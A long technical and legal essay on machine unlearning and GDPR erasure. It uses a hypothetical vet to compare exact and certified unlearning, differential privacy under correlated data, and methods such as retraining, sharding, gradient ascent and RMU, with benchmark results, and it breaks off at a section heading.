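Machine unlearning starts with a trained model and a set of documents to remove. Xu and colleagues define unlearning as exact if the updated model's weights have the same probability distribution as the weights that retraining on the remaining documents would produce.

The definition refers to a distribution because training is partly random, for example in the weights' starting values and the order of the documents. Two retrained models will therefore differ, and the updated model does not have to match either exactly. Xu and colleagues stress that giving the same answers to a limited set of prompts is not enough.

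There is also a looser definition, called certified or (ε, δ)-unlearning, which Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, describe as inspired by differential privacy. In its usual form it requires, for every set *S* of possible models,

> Pr[updated model ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. The δ (delta) is a small additional allowance. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning.

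The two definitions are so closely related that a company can sometimes satisfy this one by doing nothing. If it trained the model with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 per document, the untouched model meets the requirement for any one document with the same ε and δ = 0. For Kovel's 50 documents, the untouched model meets it only at ε = 5.

Unlearning and the EDPB's comparison use the same standard, a model trained without the person's data. But the unlearning definitions cover every difference between the models, including those unrelated to Kovel. They also take the list of documents as given. Xu and colleagues note that a request may concern a fact that came from unknown records, and that a convenient list can leave out documents that contributed to that fact. If the company lists the newspaper report but misses the forum thread, it can unlearn everything on its list exactly, and the model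 can still output the story.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues cite a further objection to judging a model by its weights. Different training sets can produce similar or even identical weights, so a match does not prove that the company left a document out. This is a problem for someone who wants proof of deletion, but it matters less to Kovel. If the company's weights were identical to those of a model trained without her documents, the model's answers could not reveal anything that depended on them.

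### Two facts about Kovel

Suppose the company does train a reference model on the same corpus without the documents about Kovel. Testers describe her to both models without her name, as a woman of her age who is a vet in that region and runs her kind of practice. They then record the probability each model gives to two statements about this vet.

| Statement | Company's model | Reference model | Ratio |
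|---|---|---|---|
| She was struck off | 0.90 | 0.04 | 22.5 |
| She owns a dog | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.02 |

Only the statement about the register depends on her data. The model trained without the documents about her assigns it a low probability, as it might for any vet. The probability that she owns a dog is nearly the same in both models, so it comes from what they learned about vets or people in general. If Kovel asked the company to remove that guess from the weights, the company would have no information specific to her to remove.

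The reference model's 0.04 is eight times the rate of 1 in 200 assumed earlier for vets in general. The test is still valid even if the model is inaccurate about vets, because it only requires that the model contain no information about Kovel.

The EDPB gives some guidance on how large a difference has to be. In a footnote on the rebuttable presumption, it asks whether the data lead to a significantly different belief, one "on which an action could turn". A farmer might well choose another vet if told there was a 90 per cent chance that this one had lost her licence. Nobody would act on the difference between 61 and 62 per cent. A rise from 4 to 15 per cent would be harder to judge, and the answer might depend on whether the user was hiring her to treat a pet or going into business with her.

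A model's ε is defined over the random choices made during training, so one pair of models is not enough to measure it. The 0.90 is the probability that one finished model gives to a statement, so the natural logarithm of 22.5, about 3.1, is not the model's ε. Another training run on the same corpus might give 0.85 or 0.95, and a difference as small as the one for the dog could easily be chance.

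If the company repeated both kinds of training many times and the averages remained 0.90 and 0.04, it could conclude that ε for all of Kovel's documents together is at least 3.1. This follows because, as Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues explain, anything computed from a differentially private result has the same protection, including a chatbot's answer. The company would still not know how large ε could be, since a different question might produce a bigger ratio.

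The company could also keep its promise of ε = 0.1 per document while its model still gave a 90 per cent probability that the vet in the description was struck off. With 50 documents, that promise allows a ratio of up to 148, and the ratio here is only 22.5.

### Harm that does not come from a person's data

The source of an inference may not matter to the person it is about. If a bank refuses a customer a loan because similar people defaulted, the customer is no better off for having been absent from the bank's old records. Comparing *D* and *D′* would reveal no problem with those records, because they contain nothing about the customer.

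*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* argues that an inference that does not depend on a person's data does not violate their privacy, but such an inference could still be unfair. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) distinguishes the ethical harms of certain statistical inferences from the privacy harms caused by collecting and using a person's data. Acs and colleagues also accept that inferences about groups can be harmful, and they want an ethics committee to review datasets before release, even those that pass their test.

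The objection is right that erasure cannot protect people from every harmful inference, but that is a poor reason to extend erasure to all of them. To stop the model from guessing that Kovel owns a dog, the company would have to remove what the model learned about vets from thousands of other people, who may not object to its use. The customer and Kovel also have some protection already, because they keep their rights over the bank's prediction and the chatbot's guess.

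### The cost of a reference model

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues call retraining "often prohibitively expensive", especially for large models and repeated requests. No company will retrain a large language model from scratch to fulfil one country vet's erasure request, and thousands of people may make similar requests.

The cost is a strong objection to requiring a new reference model for every request, but a much weaker objection to defining dependence by the comparison, because many cases are clear without a new model. A model that produces Kovel's whole story correctly with web search off very probably learned it from text about her. At the other extreme, the company can use the rebuttable presumption for her dog.

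The comparison is most useful for facts between these extremes. Suppose the model generates the statement that Kovel mainly treats horses, and her region is known for breeding them. The model could have learned this from her practice's website or inferred it from the region. Telling which happened requires an estimate of what the model would have generated without her data, and the company may be able to produce that estimate with less computation than retraining the whole model would take.

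Although the comparison is expensive, the company cannot simply assume the result it prefers. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, a company that claims its model is anonymous has to provide the evidence. Without a comparison or a good argument from general knowledge, the company has not shown that the statement about the horses is independent of Kovel's data.

### The legal judgement in "meaningful"

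Acs and colleagues distinguish the basis of an inference from its nature. The basis is the data the inference depends on, which may come from one or a few people or from a large group, and an experiment can establish which. The nature is whether someone could use the inference to discriminate against people or harm them, for instance socially or financially. They describe judging this as partly subjective, with ethical and legal elements.

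The EDPB's word "meaningful" covers both whether a statement relies on a person's data and whether it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests. The table of probabilities shows that "she was struck off" relies on Kovel's data, but it doesn't show whether the statement is liable to affect her rights and interests, so a lawyer has to decide that. In this case the decision is easy, since the statement could drive away her clients.

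Trivial facts are harder to assess. Dwork and Roth give the example of Mr T, who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. Any single purchase would seem harmless, but from the change an analyst might conclude that he has type 2 diabetes, and that conclusion could harm him whether or not it is correct. The EDPB partly allows for this, because it wants controllers to analyse further any inference that seems unimportant but could lead to a specific and meaningful one when combined with the data.

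For an erasure request, the company may not need to make this judgement, because Article 17 does not require the data to be harmful. If the model learned from a local news story that Kovel once treated a prize bull, that fact relates to her by its content, however little it affects her. If she has a ground for erasure and no exception applies, the company cannot keep the fact merely because it is trivial. On this reading, the part of the No Inference criterion that matters for erasure is whether the inference relies on her data. The part about effects on her rights and interests helps to decide whether a dataset is anonymous, but Kovel should not have to meet it as an extra condition for erasure.

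## When other people's data reveal the person

To train a reference model without Kovel's data, the company first has to decide which documents contain it. Scraped web text isn't labeled by whom it is about, and other people wrote most of what a reader could learn about her.

### Which documents to leave out

The company could draw up its list in four ways, each adding to the one before:

| What the company leaves out | Examples | What a model could still learn about Kovel |
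|---|---|---|
| Documents she wrote | Her practice's website, her forum posts | Nearly everything about the hearing, because the newspaper reported it |
| Also documents that name her | The newspaper report, the board's notice | The story of "the vet who lost her licence", from the forum thread |
| Also documents that describe her without a name | The forum thread | Whatever other people's records imply about her |
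| Also correlated records of relatives, colleagues and clients | A colleague's CV, her brother's post about his health | General patterns, such as how many country vets own a dog |

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, use a text conversation to show how private information can remain after some messages are deleted. Alice tells Bob about her divorce. Deleting Alice's messages would leave Bob's reply, in which he asks about custody of her children, and deleting the whole conversation would still leave Bob's later message telling Charlie the news. They also found a real email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife. The wife had written nothing, so a search for documents she wrote would have missed the email.

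The EDPB's draft guidelines require more than a search by author or name. In the leave-one-out test, the comparison data must exclude everything that relates to the person, so the company has to leave out the forum thread. The draft is less clear about the post by Kovel's brother. Under its glossary, one piece of information can belong to several people's records. Information about a relative can also relate to Kovel through its purpose or effect. The post might therefore be data about her brother alone while it is in the corpus, and become data about Kovel too once an insurer uses it to assess her.

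### Facts that follow from other facts

Suppose a colleague's CV says he ran a horse practice in Kovel's village for 14 months. It doesn't mention her, but anyone who knows the practice is hers can work out that she was away.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied deductions like this in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In their example, a model that no longer produces the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross may still produce the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and that he is Camila's husband. Anyone who extracts both can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child under the paper's simple rules, which ignore stepchildren. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from what the model retains.

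To test this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Removing one fact could require removing more than ten. They tried four unlearning methods on four models, using 55 facts as targets for removal. No method removed at least 80 per cent of the facts it needed to remove while leaving at least 80 per cent of the others intact. The models were small by today's standards, and the methods did better on the larger ones.

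The company must also decide whose facts to remove. It can protect Camila by removing either the fact about her husband or the fact about Wyatt's father, which is not about her. For more than half of the facts in the dataset, the researchers' program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove, and logic alone does not determine which set to choose.

Rules about family relationships give definite answers, but most real connections are only probable, as *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out. The colleague may have taken over the practice because Kovel was ill, or for some other reason. To handle such cases, we need a measure of how much one person's record changes the probability of a fact about another.

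### A hereditary condition in the family

Suppose Kovel's brother writes on a public forum, under his own name, that he has a hereditary condition. The probability that he reports it is 0.5 if Kovel has the condition and 0.01 if she does not. The ratio is

> 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and ln 50 ≈ 3.9

This logarithm is the leakage about Kovel. If 2 per cent of people have the condition, the odds that she has it are 2 to 98 before anyone reads the post. Multiplying by 50 gives 100 to 98, so the probability rises from 2 per cent to just over 50 per cent.

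Even if the company deletes every document that Kovel wrote or that mentions or describes her, the leakage from the post will still be 3.9. A leave-one-out test based on that deletion would also miss the leakage, because the post is in both training sets and supports the same inference in both models. As with the survey of the six-person team, matching results do not point to a general pattern, because the inference comes from one brother.

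### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy usually limits the effect of changing one record. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* shows what this leaves out, using the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. If Ada changes the record she submits, the published result can change only within the limit set by ε. But if Ada's actual health were different, Byron's might be too. Both records would then change, and the effect on the result could be twice as large.

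*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) gives an extreme case, in which Athena has an identical twin whose record always matches hers. Neither record can change without the other, so the limit for Athena is 2ε. If the database holds *n* clones of Athena, the limit is *n*ε. The arithmetic is the same as for the 50 documents about Kovel, except that the records here belong to different people.

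Differential privacy still works well when only one relative has written about the condition. If the company trained its model with ε = 0.1 per document, the brother's one post could leak at most 0.1 about Kovel through the model, compared with 3.9 to anyone who reads the post directly. The protection weakens when parents, cousins and siblings have all written about the condition several times each.

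Researchers disagree about how to describe this weakness. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) states that the original guarantee is meaningful only when records are independent. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* argues that the guarantee needs no such assumption, because it limits only the effects of a record, not what other records imply. The second description is more accurate, but it offers little comfort to someone who wants to keep a diagnosis secret, since other people's records may still reveal it.

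### Inferential and Pufferfish privacy

Inferential privacy measures what Kovel is worried about, which is how much an observer's beliefs about her change. In Ghosh and Kleinberg's definition, a computation has ν-inferential privacy (ν is the Greek letter nu) if, for any two possible values of her data and any output,

> odds after seeing the output ≤ e^ν × odds before seeing it

When everyone's data are independent, ν equals ε. When they are correlated, ν can be much larger, but Ghosh and Kleinberg prove a limit for correlations that are weak enough. They give each correlation between two people a strength and add up the strengths for each person. If no total exceeds 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ. This limit is 4ε for totals up to 0.5 and 20ε for totals up to 0.9. Once totals exceed 1, ν can be arbitrarily large compared with ε.

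Some assumption about the correlations is therefore unavoidable. *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) summarises a "no free lunch" theorem that Machanavajjhala proved with Daniel Kifer. According to the theorem, nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what an attacker already knows.

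Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework requires the data holder to write those assumptions down. As Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, set it out, there are three parts:

- the secrets, such as "Kovel has the condition" and "Kovel does not have the condition";
- the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart;
- the set of probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data, such as models of how the condition runs in families.

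For every distribution in the set and every pair of secrets, the probability of any output may differ between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε.

Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with a count of flu cases in a workplace. Ordinary differential privacy adds enough noise to hide whether Alice is in the data. But flu is contagious, so if Alice is ill, several colleagues probably are too, and the noisy count can still reveal her illness. Alice can't protect herself by staying out of the data, because her employer decides for the whole group. One remedy is to treat everyone who might infect each other as a single record, but the noise then grows with the group's size. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) calls the noise "unmanageable" for large groups. Pufferfish lets the data holder add noise in proportion to how far flu typically spreads, which can mean adding much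 less noise.

The protection depends on how accurately the correlations are modeled. Song and colleagues show that a slightly wrong model weakens privacy only a little, but a badly wrong one can weaken it a lot. Geneticists can say how a condition runs in families, but nobody has a comparable model of how a colleague's CV correlates with a disciplinary hearing. Pufferfish guarantees also do not always combine predictably when someone publishes several results from the same data, which is a serious drawback for a chatbot that answers millions of questions.

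### Deleting correlated records

All these methods add noise to a result. In *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (October 2026), Massny, Bitar and colleagues instead ask which other records to delete. They argue for a stronger right to be forgotten, under which the data holder must remove the requested item and also limit what the remaining data reveal about it.

They start with a row of items *X*₀, *X*₁, …, *Xₙ*, of which someone wants *X*₀ forgotten. The data holder removes it, then either releases each remaining item unchanged or redacts it, which leaves a visible gap. If *Y* is the resulting row, the leakage is

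> the logarithm of the largest possible value of Pr[*Y* = *y* | *X*₀ = *x*] / Pr[*Y* = *y* | *X*₀ = *x′*]

where *y* can be any output and *x* and *x′* any two values of the forgotten item. A leakage of zero means that the output is equally likely whatever *X*₀ was. The data holder sets a limit on the leakage and tries to keep as many items as possible. Utility is the average share of the remaining items that survive.

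In their numerical example, ten items follow the forgotten one, and each is 0 or 1. After a 0, the next item is 1 with probability 0.01. After a 1, the next is 0 with probability 0.8. Each item depends on the past only through the item just before it, which makes the row a Markov chain. It could be a daily log in which 1 means that someone was ill. From these two probabilities we can calculate how much each day would leak about day 0 if the data holder always released it:

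| Day | Leakage if the entry is 1 | Leakage if the entry is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Suppose the limit is 0.2. Day 1 exceeds it whether its value is 0 or 1, so the data holder must always redact that day. Days 4 to 10 are safe to release together, because the later days reveal nothing about day 0 beyond what day 4 reveals. On days 2 and 3, a 0 is harmless but a 1 reveals too much. The data holder has to redact some of the harmless 0s as well as the 1s, because otherwise every gap would mean a 1.

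Redacting everything on days 1 to 3 keeps 70 per cent of the items. With these probabilities, a scheme that redacts all the 1s on days 2 to 4 but only some of the 0s can keep about 77 per cent. Massny and colleagues show how to find the best scheme of this kind by treating the permitted leakage as a budget, so that redacting more now can allow the data holder to keep more later.

The case of Kovel's brother is the shortest possible chain, with her condition as *X*₀ and his report as *X*₁. If he reports nothing, that leaks something too, because it is about twice as likely if she is healthy (0.99 against 0.5, a leakage of about 0.7). With a limit of 0.2, the company must delete his record whatever it contains. With a looser limit of 1, it must delete every report of the condition and also a share *q* of the records that report nothing, so that

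> (0.5 + 0.5*q*) / (0.01 + 0.99*q*) ≤ e^1 ≈ 2.72

which requires *q* to be at least 0.22. To hide the condition of one sibling, the company would have to delete more than a fifth of the records in which the other sibling reported nothing of the kind.

This model differs greatly from web text. Its items are separate and take only two values (Massny and colleagues name larger sets of values as future work), and known probabilities connect them. A forum post may mention ten people and correlate with thousands of other documents in ways nobody has measured. Utility is also just a count, so losing a medical textbook lowers it no more than losing a shopping list. The method selects data before anyone uses them, so it could help the company choose what to train on, but it does not remove anything from existing weights.

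The observation about gaps does carry over to text. If a chatbot discusses the health of everyone in a family except Kovel, the omission may suggest something about Kovel.

### Genomes and relatives

Lawyers are discussing a similar problem with genetic data. *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou's analysis of the EDPB's draft from October 2026, describes a hospital that wants to share whole-genome sequences with a research institute. The hospital removes names and birthdates, and the institute gets no key and no access to the hospital's records. But a patient may be identifiable through a relative's genetic data, which neither the hospital nor the institute holds.

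The draft does not yet address this scenario. The institute with the closely guarded table of diagnoses could ignore patients' relatives as recipients because they would almost certainly never see the table. But Chatzitheodorou points out that somebody else might still use the relatives' genetic data to identify the patients. Whether those data count as a means of identification determines whether the GDPR applies to the institute at all, and whether anyone may put the sequences in an open repository.

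In the genome case, a relative's data would put a name to an anonymous record, whereas Kovel's brother reveals a new fact about her to readers who already know who she is. Relatives can also help identify people in ordinary text, as when the EU anti-fraud office's press release mentioned that the scientist's father worked at the host university. The hospital in the genome case can protect the patient without involving the relative, by refusing to share the patient's sequence. The chatbot company has already deleted Kovel's records, and only her brother's post is left.

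### The narrow and the wide reading

Erasing Kovel can mean removing only the data about her or, more broadly, also limiting what can be inferred about her from other people's data.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, commented in 2016 on a blog post by Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. He distinguished between data that come *from* a person and data *about* a person, and said that differential privacy hides only the first. He doubted that people have a right to suppress a relative's genome to protect their own, and wrote, "In a very real sense, your genomic information is not *your* secret." Mittal replied that in social, communication and genetic data, withholding one's own record often fails to keep the secret, and that users may not get the protection they expect.

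McSherry's distinction works for surveys, but erasure has to cover more than the data that come from the person. Kovel most wants the newspaper report removed, and she did not write it. The GDPR protects information *relating to* her, whoever wrote it. So even a narrow reading has to cover everything in the first three rows of the table of documents, and only the fourth row is in dispute.

One argument for the wide reading is that Kovel cares about what people can find out, so her request achieves little if they can learn the same thing from her brother's post. A company could also exploit the narrow reading by deleting a customer's file but keeping the whole family's files to predict what the deleted file contained.

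Deleting other people's data to protect Kovel also removes their records and their speech. Her brother may have posted to help others with the condition, and he has the same rights as she does, including freedom of expression. If Kovel can have his post deleted because it reveals something about her genes, he can have hers deleted for the same reason. The company would also have to identify her relatives and the illnesses that run in the family, which would leave it with a more detailed file on her than it had before she asked.

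The narrow reading seems better to me as a rule for what the company must delete, though "about her" has to include more than documents that describe her. If the company keeps the family's files to predict her health, those files relate to her because of their purpose, and her request should cover them. It should not cover her brother's post, which the company keeps as one of billions of documents and never uses to assess her. If the chatbot infers her condition from the post, the inference is personal data about her, and she has rights over it but no claim to the post.

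Camila's case also suggests a remedy that affects her brother less. The inference about Kovel depends on knowing that her brother has the condition and that she is his sister. The second fact is about her, and the company could remove it from the model while leaving his post alone. The chatbot would then no longer connect the two for a stranger, though Kovel's neighbours could still make the inference because they already know the family.

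## What removal methods do to a model's knowledge of a person

Once the company has decided which facts about Kovel to remove, it must choose a method. The options range from adding a filter, which leaves the model unchanged, to training a new model. Cheaper methods generally leave more information about Kovel in the weights.

### Filtering the name

A filter needs no training. The company can check the chatbot's draft answers for "Ana Kovel", block questions that contain the name, or add a hidden instruction to every conversation telling the model not to discuss her. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls such instructions generally imprecise. The weights don't change, so the model retains everything it learned about Kovel. The filter also blocks answers about anyone else named Ana Kovel.

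Because a filter has to store what it blocks, deleting something from the model may not delete it from the system. For example, Bogen and colleagues note that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to contain information about what he looks like.

Xu and colleagues describe a related technique that puts altered examples of the unwanted data before each question, which makes the model less confident about that data. It worked in classification tests, but it depends on the examples staying in the prompt. To make the model forget Kovel this way, the company would have to put text about her in every conversation.

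### Replacing the name in the corpus

The company could also replace "Ana Kovel" with something else in every document. It would then have to train a new model on the edited text, because editing the documents doesn't change the existing model.

If the replacement is thorough, a user who types Kovel's name into the new model learns nothing about the hearing. But the question about the struck-off vet still brings up the hearing, as it does with the name block, although here the model never learned the name.

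If the company replaces Kovel's name with the same code in every document, the model can still combine everything the documents say about her. Using a different code in each document makes combining harder, but each document still describes her. An invented name that sounds real could attach the story to an innocent person with that name.

### Retraining without her documents

Retraining from scratch on a corpus without Kovel's documents produces the model that formal definitions of unlearning use as their standard, but it requires a full training run. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a company could collect many people's requests and handle them in one run, but it might still have to retrain many times.

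To measure what retraining achieves, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a memorisation score from earlier work:

> score = Pr[correct answer | trained with the example] − Pr[correct answer | trained without it]

The probabilities are averages over many training runs. If we apply the score loosely to the invented figures for Kovel, it is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 for "she was struck off" and 0.62 − 0.61 = 0.01 for "she owns a dog". Retraining lowers the probability of the first statement by 0.86, to 0.04. Unusual examples tend to have the highest scores, because a model could not have predicted them from the rest of its data. Retraining therefore works best on the kind of fact Kovel most wants removed.

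But this holds only if the company removes every document that contains the story. If the forum thread includes as much of it as the newspaper report, the report's score may be close to zero, and removing the report alone changes almost nothing. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. CommonCanvas can still draw a recognisable Mickey because he appears in people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

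Even perfect retraining can create new risks. Xu and colleagues note that comparing a model before and after an update can reveal what the developer removed, so someone who kept the old version could find Kovel's story this way. Retraining may also put other people's data at risk. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some computations that are safe without deletions, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset just by making deletion requests. The number of records the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

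### Training in separable shards

A developer that expects deletion requests can reduce the computation needed for retraining. The best-known method, SISA, divides the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. It adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model after each one. When someone asks for deletion, the developer goes back to the last version saved before that person's data was added and retrains only from there.

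This removes the listed documents as completely as full retraining does. But the developer has to store all the saved versions and run several models for every answer, and each model is weaker because it learns from only part of the data. The developer also has to plan for it from the start. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B to it afterwards.

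The saving also shrinks when a person appears in many documents. Suppose the company scatters its corpus at random over 100 shards, and 50 documents tell Kovel's story. The expected number of shards with at least one of them is

> 100 × (1 − 0.99^50) ≈ 40

The company would have to retrain about 40 of its 100 models for one person. With five shards, it would almost certainly have to retrain all of them. It could put everything about Kovel into one shard, but it would have to find those documents before training and do the same for everyone else in the corpus.

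### Protecting the data before training

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement called EUPG, which works in four steps:

1. The developer makes a protected copy of the training data, using either differential privacy or a form of k-anonymity.
2. It trains a base model on the protected copy and keeps that model.
3. It trains the base model a little further on the original data, to recover the lost accuracy, and puts the result into service.
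4. When someone asks for deletion, it discards the model in service, returns to the base model and repeats the further training without that person's data.

The k-anonymous version groups similar records into clusters of at least *k* and shuffles the quasi-identifiers within each cluster, so the probability of linking a person to the right record is at most 1/*k*. Later training cannot undo the shuffling. After a deletion, the person's record influences the new model only through the protected copy.

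The researchers used three tables of personal data, on income, heart disease and credit, and a set of small images. In the main tests, they set *k* to 30 and ε to 1. Neural networks trained on the tables took five passes through the data after each request, instead of the 50 that full training took, and reached similar accuracy. After the deletion, attempts to work out whether given data were in a model's training set, known as membership inference, did little better than guessing. A second type of model lost some accuracy, especially with differential privacy.

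The proof assumes "no known dependencies between forgotten and retained data". This is slightly weaker than independence, because the two sets may be connected as long as the attacker doesn't know of a connection that would help. The developer is responsible for finding all the person's data. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues say that all the unlearning literature makes this assumption, often without stating it, and they are right that ordinary retraining has the same gap.

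The assumption fails easily in Kovel's case. If the company misses the forum thread, the further training teaches the new model her story again. Her neighbours also know who her brother is and which practice she ran, so they can connect her to documents that remain.

EUPG has three other limits. It counts as erasure only if anonymising does, which nobody has settled for the EU as a whole. There is also no obvious way to make a protected copy of a web corpus. The software can shuffle the ages in the income table between similar people, but a newspaper report about a hearing isn't divided into columns that it could shuffle in the same way. Finally, the model in service before a request has no formal protection, because it was trained further on the original data.

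### Forgetting someone whose data are gone

Most methods that alter an existing model need the person's documents, because they train the model against those documents. If a company responds to Kovel by promptly deleting the newspaper report, it may no longer be able to use the report to change the model's weights.

*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image models. Its system connects a model to a separate memory with one entry per person, which combines the features of that person's images. The model does not name people; it might estimate someone's age group from a photograph. When a person asks to be forgotten, the developer deletes their entry and briefly retrains the model using one new sample from that person and the data of everyone who stays. This was up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining,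 not counting the time needed to prepare the memory.

The method is "data-absent" only in a narrow sense, because the developer needs the original images to build the memory and everyone else's data when the request arrives. Fan and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, since information about the person may remain in the main model's weights. They also treat the memory entries as privacy-sensitive.

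For a chatbot, the equivalent would be an index of everyone in the corpus, with an entry for Kovel that the company could delete on request. The company would have to create that entry before she asked, even if it had no other file on her.

### Gradient ascent and preference-based methods

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the trained model without guaranteeing that the result matches retraining. It takes far less computation than retraining, so most unlearning research on language models has concentrated on it.

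Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make each passage of the corpus more probable. Gradient ascent instead makes the passages to be forgotten, such as the sentences of the newspaper report, progressively less probable. The method has no built-in stopping point, and if it continues, the model can lose its ability to write sensible text about anything. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on data they want to keep.

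Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted text as a response to avoid and slows down as it succeeds. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives a passage, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Differentiating the NPO formula shows that its push against the passage, compared with gradient ascent, has the strength

> 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start *r* = 1 and the strength is 1, the same as gradient ascent. With β = 0.4, the strength falls to about 0.27 once the passage is a hundred times less probable than before, and to about 0.05 when it is ten thousand times less probable.

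Both methods lower the probability of particular sentences, which makes other text more likely. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found that the probability can move to paraphrases, so the model no longer produces the target sentence but still gives the same information in other words. If the company trains against "Ana Kovel was struck off", the model may become more likely to write that the board took away her licence.

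### Editing internal representations

Other methods work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Xu and colleagues describe RMU, which trains the model so that unwanted text produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while the activations for other text stay as they were. The model then processes a question about Kovel's hearing as something close to noise. RMU lowered one model's scores on questions about biological and cyber weapons while largely preserving its general knowledge. It preserves activations only for the kinds of text that the developer includes in a sample of text to protect.

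PISCES, another method in their survey, looks for the directions in the weights that represent one concept and edits only those. It damaged other knowledge less than the methods its developers compared it with, and the concept was harder to teach back to the model. It depends on a separate tool that breaks the model's activations down into recognisable features. The tool may find a feature for a famous person or a field of knowledge, but there may be no separate feature for a vet who appears in a few local documents.

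Editing can also replace one fact with another, but when Nolte and colleagues tried this with the US president's name, the model gave the old answer again after they reworded the prompt. Replacing a fact about Kovel would also teach the model something false about her.

Stronger removal isn't always better. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, RMU suppressed memorised facts more than SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but ranked below it overall because it made the model less useful. Another method suppressed the facts so strongly that its model differed noticeably from the reference model, which lowered its privacy score. A suspiciously improbable answer can show that someone removed it.

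Removal can damage knowledge that has no obvious connection to the target, and standard tests of general ability can miss the damage. Some studies in the survey found unexpected gaps in models' knowledge, and one found that removing a narrow topic can make a model misbehave more broadly. If the company trains against the report about Kovel, it should also check the model's answers about other vets, the board's procedures and her region.

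### From TOFU and MUSE to whole people

Much of this work developed around two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE. In TOFU, developers take a model trained on information about invented authors and try to make it forget some of them. MUSE uses books and news articles and scores six aspects of unlearning. Both include a reference model trained without the unwanted data. But Yoon, Jun and No point out in *Position* (2026) that several later studies used TOFU without its reference model and counted any failure to give the old answer as forgetting. MUSE itself scores two of its six aspects, word-for-word memorisation and retained knowledge, by how little of the old answer the model reproduces.

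On a scale like that, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, but a reference model would score lower because it would sometimes guess correctly.

Neither benchmark tests whether a person is still recognisable after the separate facts about them are removed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, tested this on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They invented 60 people, each with 25 attributes and about 24 images of faces, fingerprints, documents and scenes with friends or relatives. They trained six models on 10,050 direct questions and answers about these people, then used seven kinds of unlearning method to remove one or five of the 60.

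They then asked questions that the models had not seen in training, in four groups:

- **Attribute access** asks for a fact about a person, given the name, face or fingerprint.
- **Identity access** asks who the person is, given an attribute, a document or an image. Some documents have the name masked.
- **Identity binding** shows two pieces of evidence about one person and asks whether they belong together. The right answer is always yes.
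- **Identity reconstruction** combines several clues, for instance to work out who a person's friend is.

The scores below are the percentages of correct answers about the five people whom the models were supposed to forget. The method, MMUN-Lang, changes only those weights in the language part of the model that are especially important for those people. The two models are Qwen3-VL models with 8 billion and 4 billion weights.

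| Test | 8B, never taught | 8B, taught | 8B, after removal | 4B, never taught | 4B, taught | 4B, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 8.1 | 98.6 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 98.6 | 44.8 |
| Identity access | 13.6 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Identity binding | 0.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Identity reconstruction | 28.9 | 71.1 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 71.1 | 75.6 |

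On the smaller model, the method more than halved the score for direct questions about attributes but slightly raised the score for reconstruction. Sun and colleagues say that reconstruction also survives on the larger model, where it scored 33.3 per cent. That is less convincing, because the same model scored 28.9 per cent, two fewer correct answers out of 45, before it had learned anything about these people.

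The larger model forgot more, but it also lost more knowledge of the 55 people it was meant to remember. Its score for their attributes fell from 100 to 64.0 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the smaller model. Most other methods fared worse. On the larger model, NPO left attribute access at 97.1 per cent, so it removed almost nothing. R2MU, a method designed for reasoning models, reduced it to 8.6 per cent, but also cut the score for everyone else to 8.2 per cent.

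### The link between a person and a fact

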